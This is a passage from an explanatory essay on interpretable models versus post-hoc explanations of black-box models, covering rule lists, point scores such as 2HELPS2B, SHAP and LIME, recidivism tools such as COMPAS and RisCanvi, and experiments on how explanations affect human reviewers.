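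Other bounds remove rules that cover too few cases to justify their penalty, and lists that only reorder the same conditions and do worse. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of reasonable size without the check for reordered lists. On data with hundreds of possible rules and thousands of cases, CORELS generally found the best list within seconds but needed about ten minutes to prove it was the best.

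That proof, called the certificate of optimality, shows that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data for the chosen λ. If the builders run out of time, they can still report how far the best list might be from the optimum. For example, if the best total so far is 0.150 and every remaining candidate has a bound of at least 0.147, no list can have a total more than 0.003 lower.

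The certificate helps builders diagnose failure. Ustun and Rudin explain that a point score may perform badly because the algorithm missed a better one or because the builders' requirements were too strict. With a certificate, the builders know the requirements were the cause. They can also run the search with and without a requirement to see how much it reduces performance. The certificate doesn't prove that the model will be accurate for new people, that the training data are right or that the model is fair.

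### The 2HELPS2B seizure score

Critically ill patients can have seizures that nobody at the bedside notices. Hospitals detect them with continuous electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Rudin puts the cost at $1,600 to $4,000 for 24 hours, so a hospital needs to know which patients to keep monitoring.

Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, built a score from 5,427 recordings at three American hospitals. They used RiskSLIM, Ustun and Rudin's algorithm for point scores, and allowed it at most six items with whole-number points. It produced this table, called 2HELPS2B:

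| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Periodic discharges or slow rhythmic activity on one side of the brain, or independent periodic discharges on both | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |

A doctor adds up the points and looks up the risk. The published risks fit the formula

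**risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score))**, where e is about 2.718.

An invented patient has had a seizure before (1 point). Her EEG shows isolated spikes (1 point) and periodic discharges on one side of the brain (1 point). The discharges come once a second, so they add no point for speed, and neither of the other features is present. Her score is 3, and since e⁰ = 1, her risk is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

Now suppose the earlier seizure was another patient's and was entered in this patient's file by mistake. The doctor subtracts a point, which gives a risk of 1/(1 + 2.718), or 27%. She can do this in her head and see exactly how much the mistake changed the estimate. Factors the table leaves out are harder to allow for. If the patient has just stopped taking epilepsy medicine, the doctor knows the risk is probably higher but has to guess by how much.

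Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues tested the table on the records of 2,111 other patients at six hospitals (*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, 2020).

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | <5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Had seizures, original patients | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Had seizures, new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

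The predictions are mostly close, but at a score of 2 the table underestimates the risk by seven percentage points in both groups. This probably matters little in practice, because the 2020 paper recommends at least 24 hours of monitoring for any score of 2 or more, and a patient whose true risk is 34% instead of 27% gets the same minimum. The paper recommends 12 hours for a score of 1 and one hour for a score of 0, though about 3% of patients who scored 0 after the first hour had a seizure within 72 hours.

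Restricting the weights to small whole numbers loses some accuracy. When Struck and colleagues let a standard method use 21 inputs and unrounded weights, the AUC rose from 0.819 to 0.837. But rounding the weights of an ordinary regression, the usual way to get a simple table, did much worse than RiskSLIM. Its predicted risks were off by 8.9 percentage points on average, compared with 2.7 for 2HELPS2B. Rounding errors can add up. If three signs each deserve 0.4 of a point, all three round to zero, and a patient with all of them loses 1.2 points.

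### Work the algorithm can't do

An algorithm can choose only among the inputs that people give it. Before running RiskSLIM, Struck and colleagues merged EEG patterns that carried similar risks and rarely occurred together. They tested cut-offs for pattern speed at intervals of half a cycle per second and chose two. The staff who entered the data had to pass an exam on recognising the patterns, because a point means little if doctors disagree about whether it applies to a patient. In the 2020 study, the researchers treated any feature that the notes didn't mention as absent, so a careless note could lower a patient's score.

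Domain experts can then check whether the model makes sense. Rudin and colleagues like to produce many interpretable models and let the experts choose, because the experts' reasons for preferring one help define what interpretable means for that task. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find every rule list that is nearly as good as the best. A benefits agency could use this method to look for a list that predicts about as well without an input such as nationality. If an expert finds a rule odd, the data may contain an error or the expert may be wrong, so the builders need to look at the cases behind the rule before they remove it.

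Experts are especially useful for spotting shortcuts, which are patterns that predict well in the training data for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images. The word identifies the type of machine, but it also predicts illness because hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move. A benefits model might similarly learn that claims from one office are more likely to be fraudulent, only because that office investigates more of them.

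An interpretable model makes a shortcut visible, but people may still not recognise it. The rule "if the claim comes from office 12, flag it" will look like a real finding to anyone who doesn't know how office 12 works. Rudin's belief that the X-ray problem could never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even an explained black box, is therefore too strong, and the researchers did notice the problem in a black box. Once the builders recognise a shortcut, they can remove the input, but they should then retrain the model and check whether another input, such as the claimant's postcode, has taken its place.

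### Large tables, images and text

Extra inputs make the search for an optimal model harder than extra cases do. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues estimated that the best methods could find optimal trees within about ten minutes for thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs. The time often grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A single continuous input such as income can become thousands of yes-or-no inputs, one for each possible cut-off (such as "income above £14,200"). Builders can test only some of the cut-offs, but they may then lose the guarantee that the tree is optimal. RiskSLIM's running time grows only in proportion to the number of cases.

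Images need a different approach, because a small model that used six pixels would be meaningless. Rudin describes a type of neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it matches the bird's head, throat and feathers to those of known sparrows and adds up the weighted similarities. A person can see which parts matched and how much each contributed. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, and nobody can read that step. The model is therefore at best partially interpretable, because a user may see that two throats matched without knowing why.

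Concept whitening, another method for images, rearranges one layer of a neural network so that each direction in it corresponds to a named concept, such as "aeroplane" or "bed". Builders supply example images of each concept. In an example from Rudin's slides, a picture in warm colours fell mainly along the "bed" direction in an early layer, where that direction seems to have represented colour more than furniture. An input with a readable name therefore may not measure what the name suggests.

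Text raises the same difficulty because single words usually mean little out of context. As with images, Rudin and colleagues recommend models that compare a new case with earlier ones and networks that separate out concepts. An agency could also turn a claimant's letter into readable inputs, such as whether it mentions a hospital stay, and apply a point score to those. If a language model extracts these inputs, that step is still a black box, but a clerk can check each input against the letter.

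## The argument for interpretable models, premise by premise

An agency that already has a complex model may see no reason to replace it with a point score or a rule list. It can keep the model and add software that explains each output. Rudin's essay, which appeared in a journal in 2019, opposes this for high-stakes decisions. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation produced afterwards can't match a black box in every case. If it did, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box.
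2. For structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age or number of past offences, builders can usually find an interpretable model that is about as accurate.
3. Complicated or secret models hide errors in the data that people feed into them.
4. Institutions therefore should not use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

This conclusion is milder than the essay's title because it allows the use of a black box that outperforms every interpretable model. Rudin says only that she has never found such a case in her work on medicine, criminal justice, energy and credit. Her argument therefore depends largely on whether interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes.

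### What an explanation can get wrong

If an explanation method agrees with a black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader can't tell which those are. At that rate, 114 of the 1,140 people flagged in the worked example would get an explanation under which they would not be flagged.

An explanation can also predict a model's output for the wrong reason. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A formula based on race might reproduce most of the model's predictions, but it would "explain" them by a fact the model never uses. Rudin thinks ProPublica, the news organisation that investigated COMPAS in 2016, made this mistake. It fitted a formula that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her criticism doesn't apply to the gap in false positive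 rates between black and white defendants, which researchers can measure without knowing how the score works.

Two widely used explanation methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes altered copies of a case, runs the black box on them and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. SHAP starts from the score of a typical person and divides the difference between that score and this person's among the inputs. The contribution of input *i* is

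**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]**

Here *d* is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't include *i*, and the sum runs over every such set. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have this person's values and the rest have typical ones. SHAP replaces the typical values with this person's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each input makes to the score.

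Suppose a model for Child Benefit gives these invented chances that a claimant has moved abroad:

| | On a British payroll | Not on a payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Return flight recorded | 2% | 6% |
| No return flight recorded | 10% | 90% |

A claimant with no return flight and no payroll record scores 90%, compared with 2% for a typical claimant who has both. If SHAP changes the flight first, the score rises by 8 points for the flight and then 80 for the payroll. If it changes the payroll first, the score rises by 4 points for the payroll and then 84 for the flight. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 46 points for the flight and 42 for the payroll and adds up to the 88-point difference.

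The arithmetic is correct, but it could easily mislead the claimant. Finding her payroll record would lower her score to 10%, because the model gives a high score only when the two facts occur together. She might instead think the score would fall by 42 points, to 48%.

The result also depends on who counts as typical. If the agency compares her with self-employed people who have a return flight but no payroll record, the flight contributes 84 points and the payroll contributes none, even though the model, the claimant and her score are the same.

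### Disagreement and manipulation

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. They trained a neural network on COMPAS data and used each method to rank the inputs by importance. For some defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements at work. In a separate survey, 86% of responses showed that practitioners either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

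Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Some methods measure how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. If a score adds 2 points per past offence, that figure is 2 for everyone. SHAP measures how far each input moves a person's score from the average, so it assigns zero to past offences for someone with the average number of them.

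A method is harder to defend when its own results vary between runs. SHAP software can do this because, to save time, it usually estimates the typical values from a random sample of people. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran it five times on the same models and people, with samples of 100. For a neural network trained on one large credit dataset, the most important input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller datasets, the usual leading input stayed first in about 96–97% of runs. When several inputs have similar effects, a small change in the numbers may be enough to change which one ranks first. Even so, an applicant told to fix "the main reason" for a refusal could get different advice from different runs.

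This ambiguity makes manipulation easy. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) points out that the people giving and receiving an explanation usually have opposing interests. An agency that has stopped a payment may want its decision to stand, and it can choose the method and comparison group that make the decision look most reasonable without stating anything false. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that outright cheating is also possible with LIME and SHAP. Both methods feed artificial cases to the model, so a dishonest owner could program the model to recognise those cases and make unobjectionable decisions on them.

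An imperfect explanation can still be informative, and Rudin partly agrees. She would call most of these outputs "summaries of predictions" and accepts that they can be useful. If SHAP shows that nationality has a large effect across thousands of claims, the builders know to investigate it, even if the breakdown for any one claimant is unreliable. An unreliable breakdown matters more to the claimant than to a clerk, who loses only a few minutes if it leads them to open the wrong document first in one case out of ten, because a claimant who appeals against the wrong reason may lose the appeal.

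Some statements about a black box are also exactly true. A lender can tell an applicant, "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt," and check this by rerunning the model. Rudin objects that many such statements are true at once, and the lender doesn't know whether this applicant would find it easier to save money or get a better-paid job. That is a fair complaint about the statement's usefulness, but the statement is still faithful to the model. Her claim that explanations "must be wrong" therefore holds for simplified copies of a whole model, but not for every statement about a single case.

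### COMPAS against three rules

Rudin's best-known evidence on accuracy is the three-rule CORELS list for predicting reoffending, which uses three inputs, while COMPAS uses more than 130. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. A court that pays for COMPAS therefore seems to get no better predictions than it could get from the CORELS list for free.

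The comparison with COMPAS is limited evidence about complexity, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it may be a black box only because it is secret. To test whether simple models are less accurate, researchers need to compare them with the best complex ones.

Rudin offers some evidence of this kind. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants were supposed to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Her team entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes. In an earlier project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. She thinks published comparisons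 exaggerate the advantage of complex methods, because journals prefer large improvements and researchers put less effort into the methods they want to beat.

Rudin worked on these projects herself, so independent evidence would carry more weight. Krishna and colleagues take the common view that complex models such as neural networks are often more accurate. Even the seizure score described earlier, which Rudin helped to develop, did slightly worse than a regression with more inputs, so choosing a simple model sometimes means a small loss in performance.

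### Why many models can fit equally well

Rudin explains the similar results by the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. The name comes from a 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Formally, if L(h) is the error rate of model h and h* is the best model of a given type, the set is

**R(ε) = { h : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε }**

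If the best model gets 30% of people wrong and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model that gets at most 31% wrong.

The set can be large because inputs overlap. Someone with many past arrests usually has many past convictions too, so a model can use either. Outcomes also depend partly on chance. Two people with identical records may behave differently after release, and no formula that uses only those records can tell them apart, so a complicated model may be little more accurate than a simple one. Limited data also make it hard to tell which model is more accurate. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of about 70%, the margin of error is roughly three percentage points, which is larger than many claimed differences between models.

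Rudin infers from this that a large and varied set of good models probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a hypothesis, and it has obvious exceptions. For example, a set could contain a million neural networks that recognise birds but no short rule list that does. Her reasoning is most persuasive for problems such as predicting reoffending, where the inputs are already meaningful and even the best predictions are poor.

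### RisCanvi

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) provides a test on data from prisons in Catalonia, which have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. The researchers worked with the region's justice department to establish who had returned to prison within five years of release. Their data covered 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi's training data. They then compared point scores with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. An outside audit had recommended CatBoost as RisCanvi's replacement.

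The table gives results for people released in 2019, whom the builders had kept out of the training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders correctly flagged and the share of non-reoffenders correctly cleared.

| | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
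| Point score | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The point score almost matched CatBoost. CatBoost had a clearer lead on the training data, 78.1% against 75.8%, but most of that lead disappeared on new people. But among the 1,881 people released in 2019, the point score would have missed about 27 more reoffenders than CatBoost and wrongly flagged about 48 fewer people. An official who worries mainly about missed reoffenders could reasonably prefer CatBoost, though changing the point score's threshold might close that gap.

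RisCanvi uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is among the easier models to read, yet it performed worst by far. Much of the improvement seems to have come from better records of who reoffended. The new point scores are also more complicated than three rules, since they can draw on 43 inputs and assign up to 100 points to a single input.

Singh and Castillo also found a drawback to having many good models. They collected 78 point scores with nearly equal accuracy and similar fairness between groups. Two models that are each wrong about 30 people in 100 could disagree about anywhere from 0 to 60 of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Two of the 78 models picked at random disagreed about only 9 people in 100. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. For the remaining 30% or so, roughly 560 of those released in 2019, the prediction depended on which model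 the prison chose.

Rudin regards this choice as an advantage, because experts can pick the model they find most sensible. The choice looks less attractive to a prisoner whom one good model rates as dangerous and another as safe. Black boxes have the same problem, since the builders of any black box could also have chosen many others. The figure of 560 may be too low, because Singh and Castillo sampled the good models and didn't find them all.

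Their remedy is to give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, so that a person is flagged only if all the models agree. In the 2019 group, this would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people than a single point score, but miss about 77 more reoffenders. They justify it by the legal principle of resolving doubt in favour of the accused, and argue for it only in decisions that punish. Each prisoner can still see the single table behind his score, although another prisoner's score may come from a different table.

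Two models can make the same prediction about a person but rely on different facts. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026), a preprint covering 24 datasets, compared SHAP rankings for models that made the same predictions and found that the rankings differed substantially in 35.4% of comparisons. The differences were greatest between types of model, such as trees and linear formulas. Each ranking may describe its own model correctly, so an agency can't learn which facts a black box relies on by building a readable model that makes the same predictions. The readable model also doesn't show why people reoffend, because another equally good model may rely on different facts.

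### The mistake in Glenn Rodriguez's file

Glenn Rodriguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery in which an employee of a car dealership died. Twenty-six years later, he was a model of rehabilitation, according to *Code of silence* (Wexler, 2017). New York's parole board still refused to release him in 2016, and an article in the AI Incident Database attributes the refusal to a high COMPAS score. Rodriguez found a mistake in one of the inputs. But the company that makes COMPAS treats the weights as a trade secret, so he couldn't show how much the mistake had raised his score, and he went back to the board the next year with the same faulty score.

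With a published point score, Rodriguez could have subtracted the points himself, as the doctor did with the seizure table. The case is strong evidence against secret models but weaker evidence against complicated ones, because he found the error without knowing the formula and needed someone to rerun the model with the right answer. The state could have given him a right to that recalculation even if COMPAS had been a neural network.

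Complexity makes mistakes more likely. Rudin notes that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. With 130 inputs and independent errors, the figure is about 73%, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. However, one wrong entry may barely change a COMPAS score, whereas a single fact can decide the prediction of a short rule list. Under the three CORELS rules, typing 4 past offences instead of 3 for a 30-year-old changes the prediction from no reoffending to reoffending. The short list produces fewer errors, and they are easier to find, but each one may do more damage.

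Secrecy also prevents outsiders from distinguishing a data error from a design choice. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), by Rudin and two colleagues, lists people with serious criminal histories but low COMPAS scores for violence. Someone may have entered their records wrongly, or COMPAS may give criminal history little weight. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) likewise counts the difficulty of checking inputs among the main problems with secret scores.

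Officials who can't see the formula may also misjudge what a score includes. Rudin reports that COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, which judges must somehow add themselves, and suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already includes it will give a serious crime too little weight. Caseworkers in Douglas County made a similar mistake when they assumed that their tool used criminal records. A one-page list of inputs would correct this kind of mistake, even for a black box, but the judge still wouldn't know how many points a more serious crime should add.

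### From the premises to a rule

Rudin suggests a law banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it would produce the missing evidence. It would still need an independent tester, since a company that wants to sell a black box has little reason to build a good interpretable model to compete with it.

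Companies have a commercial reason to resist either requirement, because a firm that charges for each prediction can't easily sell a three-rule model that anyone can copy. Rudin proposes paying developers a lump sum and then publishing the model. Interpretable models also take more skilled work to build, though she argues that in high-stakes settings this work costs less than a flawed decision.

Fraud detection raises a more serious difficulty, because people can exploit rules they can read. Rudin replies that a good score should reward real improvement, as when a borrower pays off debts to raise a credit score and becomes a safer borrower. That reply fails when an input is only a sign of fraud. If a benefits agency announces that it flags claims sharing a bank account, fraudsters will open more accounts and keep filing false claims. An agency could keep an interpretable model confidential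 while letting auditors and courts read it. The agency's staff could then find faults in the model, but claimants would be in much the same position as Rodriguez.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine doesn't normally demand this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't fully explain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They rely on trials, and sometimes a treatment with a convincing explanation turns out to do harm. On this view, an institution should judge a model by its accuracy in careful tests and not reject it just because nobody can follow its calculations.

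Rudin's rule applies only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. London's point defeats a ban on everything that people don't understand, which she doesn't propose. If two drugs worked equally well and doctors understood only one, they would have some reason to prefer that one, since they could better predict when it might fail.

Her essay also suggests the reply that tests can miss a model's flaws. The chest X-ray model that relied on the word "portable" could pass a test at hospitals that labelled their images the same way, then fail at a hospital with different equipment. A drug can also work differently in new patients, but its effect doesn't depend on how a hospital labels its images. London could answer that the model should be tested in more hospitals.

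The two positions may suit different institutions. The MASAI trial tested breast-screening software without anyone needing to follow its calculations, because doctors could later count the missed cancers. That is close to what London asks for. Courts and benefit agencies rarely have such reliable outcomes to test against. Without them, a test can't replace reading the model, because the test and the model may contain the same error.

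### Images, text and written reasons

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy mainly to structured data, and acknowledges that neural networks greatly improved image recognition. She reports that the prototype networks described earlier are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. Her example uses pictures of birds, though, and identifying birds is very different from diagnosing cancer.

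Explanations of image models can also be incomplete or inconsistent. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output, but doesn't show how the network used them. In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph of a dog produces nearly the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Krishna and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.001) between two methods that rate individual pixels. LIME and SHAP agreed much more closely when they rated larger patches, with a correlation of about 0.90. So explanation methods for image models don't always disagree, and an agency would have to test the one it plans to use.

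The explanation methods disagreed more severely on text. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. Post-hoc explanations of text are often unreliable, but an agency may have no interpretable model of similar accuracy to use instead. In that case, Rudin's rule wouldn't forbid the black box, and the agency would have to rely on testing or avoid using a model for that decision.

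A language model can write its own reasons, such as "flagged because the rent on the form is higher than the rent in the tenancy agreement". No separate method produces these reasons, so they don't quite fit the usual definition of a post-hoc explanation. If the model writes them after its verdict, they have the same weakness as post-hoc explanations, because they are new text and not a record of the calculation. If it writes them first, they are part of the calculation and can affect the verdict, since the model generates each word partly from the words before it. Other facts in the file can still influence the verdict without appearing in the reasons.

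An agency can test written reasons by changing details in the file. If it corrects the rent and the flag remains, the stated reason wasn't necessary for the flag. If it changes only the claimant's nationality and the flag disappears, the reasons left out something important. Passing such tests on a few hundred files would be encouraging but wouldn't guarantee that the next set of reasons is complete.

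A written reason can also be useful even if it didn't cause the flag. If the two rents differ, the clerk has grounds to query the claim, and she can confirm the difference from the documents in a minute. But the written reason doesn't explain why the model flagged this claimant and passed another with the same discrepancy. An auditor would have to compare many files to find out whether the model treats some groups more harshly.

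## What an explanation does for the reviewer and for the person affected

Suppose a model flags a claim because the rent on the form is higher than the rent in the tenancy agreement. The clerk would want to know this to check whether the flag is wrong, while the claimant, who may already be sure that it is, would want to know it to get the decision changed.

An explanation can help the reviewer without helping the person affected, or the reverse. If the agency shows its point score only to staff, the clerk can use it, but the claimant doesn't know what to dispute. If the agency tells the claimant that it would have paid her if the rent figures on her two documents had matched, she knows which document to correct. This explanation helps the clerk less, because the clerk doesn't know what rent the claimant pays.

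Experiments on whether explanations help people catch a model's errors have mostly been disappointing. Many people still expect explanations to help reviewers. Even Gaube and colleagues, who think oversight fails easily, say explainability may be a prerequisite for good oversight.

### House prices and extra bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Participants saw the same eight facts about each flat and almost always the same predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw the predictions without the formula. The formula used either two of the facts or all eight.

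The researchers ended the test with unusual flats, including an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model did not account for how unusual that combination was and added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a formula based on two facts were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box that used eight facts. For the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the model's inflated price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same results.

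The other two experiments help to explain why. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, some saw a warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to move further from the model's inflated prices, and among those who saw it, the formula again made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably gave people too much to take in, so they studied the numbers and overlooked how unusual the flat was.

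The participants were members of the public who used one simple formula for a few minutes. A caseworker who has used the same point score for a year may no longer find it distracting, but could start to anticipate it. In a pilot, after people had worked with the two-fact formula, the first guesses they made before seeing the model's prediction moved closer to that prediction. An agency that asks staff to judge a case before they see the score may therefore get a less independent opinion than it expects, because the staff have memorized the formula.

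The formula distracted people who were examining one flat, but it helped the researchers examine the model. They chose the odd flats by reading the formula and noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms, a fault that would have been harder to find in a black box.

### Explanations and team accuracy

Many earlier studies had found that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of the studies they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised, whether or not those people saw explanations. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when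 it is wrong.

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from law-school admission tests. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some of them also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer.

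On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written or selected them.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people agree with it more, so they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An average can hide these opposite effects. On the book reviews, however, the explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were obvious to a human reader, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants saw them and learned to be wary. Participants also found out after every answer whether they had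 been right, which is feedback that few benefits clerks get.

### Prompts to think first

Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people. One asked people to decide first, then let them revise their decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Another delayed the suggestion for 30 seconds, and the third hid it until the person clicked a button.

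Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The researchers simulated the AI and programmed it to make a mistake on a quarter of the questions. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI with an ordinary explanation | 8% | 56% |
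| AI with a think-first prompt | 27% | 57% |

The prompts more than tripled the share of people who avoided the AI's mistakes, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Across all questions, the prompts made almost no difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with an ordinary explanation and 67% with a prompt. The prompts made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) interpret the experiment the same way in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

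Whether a prompt is worth using therefore depends on how often the advice is wrong. If the AI in this experiment had been wrong on only 10% of questions, the same rates would have made the prompts slightly harmful overall. In the worked example about benefit claims, 86% of the flags are wrong, so a prompt would do much more good than harm if clerks behaved like these participants.

When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less, so an agency that chooses its software by staff preference may choose badly. For the whole task, including the choice of replacement, the prompts significantly improved results on the AI's mistakes only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

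### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later research is more mixed. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 others to correct spelling and grammar. Some saw a full explanation of the AI's suggestion, and some saw a partial one meant to make them work out the rest. Both reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but the full explanation worked better.

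This result probably differs from the earlier ones because people can check these answers on the spot, by adding up the distances along a path or looking closely at a sentence. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit, so an explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes checking easier. A reason such as "the two rents differ" makes checking easier. An explanation of why a family has a high risk score may not, because nobody can look up what the family will do next year.

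Prompts have done less well in some recent tests. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot steered 150 people towards poor choices, such as a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. People followed its advice 72% of the time without help, and 54% of the time when they saw a well-timed warning. When the warning also required a written reply, the figure was 63%, which was not reliably different from either. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. *AI Watchdog* also cites research by Vejandla and colleagues on mental-health emergencies, in which prompts failed to protect people from a biased AI. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that people give to language models, reports that some studies find prompts can increase automation bias.

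Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, pooled earlier experiments on classification tasks. People did better with an AI that gave explanations than they did alone, but the explanations were not the main reason for the improvement. The type of explanation hardly mattered, while the effect varied with the studies' risk of bias. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which covers 4,589 participants, also describes conflicting results in the literature, with some studies finding improvements and others finding negligible or negative effects. A vendor can truthfully say that staff decide better with its explainable AI than alone, but to credit the explanations, it would have to compare that AI with the same AI without them.

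### Why explanations mislead reviewers

Overload explains the house-price results but not the results with highlighted words in a short beer review. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely evaluate each explanation, and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent and then trust the AI in general without good reason. *Who Does What?* cites a similar finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations lead people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

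An accurate explanation can also fail to reveal which fact is wrong. In the meal experiment, the simulated AI made its mistakes by failing to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave correct figures for the replacements it suggested. If it missed the rice, nothing on the screen looked false, and a participant could find the mistake only by comparing the list with the photograph.

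Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that even think-first designs explain only the machine's own recommendation. He proposes that software instead help people test several possible answers. This is appealing because a clerk who sees the evidence for both paying and stopping can weigh one against the other. Bansal and colleagues tried a simple version that highlighted words supporting each answer. It didn't significantly improve accuracy, although showing both sides when the AI was unsure did make people less inclined to follow the AI.

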